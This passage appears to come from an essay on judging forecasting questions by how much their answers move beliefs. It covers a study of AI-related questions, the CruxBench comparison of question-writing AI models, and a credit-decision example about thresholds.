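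The questions that would be settled by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For example, a popular question about Ray Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test scored 0.27% of the maximum, while a question about whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like their savings, elections or the internet scored 3.55%. These numbers are rough because there were only eight forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the process took a lot of work, including more than 20 interviews.

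Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of topic. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) had eight AI models generate questions, then measured, in bits of information, how far a prediction market moved when each question was settled. For example, one market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. A question from one model was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the market moved by 0.135 bits when they arrested two. Another model's question required a suspect to be arrested and charged. The charges came four days later, when traders had already priced in most of the news, and the market moved by only 0.002 bits.

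Good questions were hard to find. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Moments chosen at random averaged 0.007, and the largest movements, which could be identified only in hindsight, averaged 0.129. More capable models tended to score higher, so newer ones may do better.

Both studies measured how far an answer moves beliefs, which is a useful guide when nobody knows what decisions will depend on those beliefs. Someone with a particular decision to make should also check whether the answer could move their estimate across the threshold where the decision changes. If news raises the supplier's estimate of the chance of default from 40% to 60%, it moves his belief by 0.117 bits, but he would have refused credit anyway. News that raises it from 8% to 10% moves his belief by 0.004 bits, but it leads him to refuse an order that would have lost him $100 on average.
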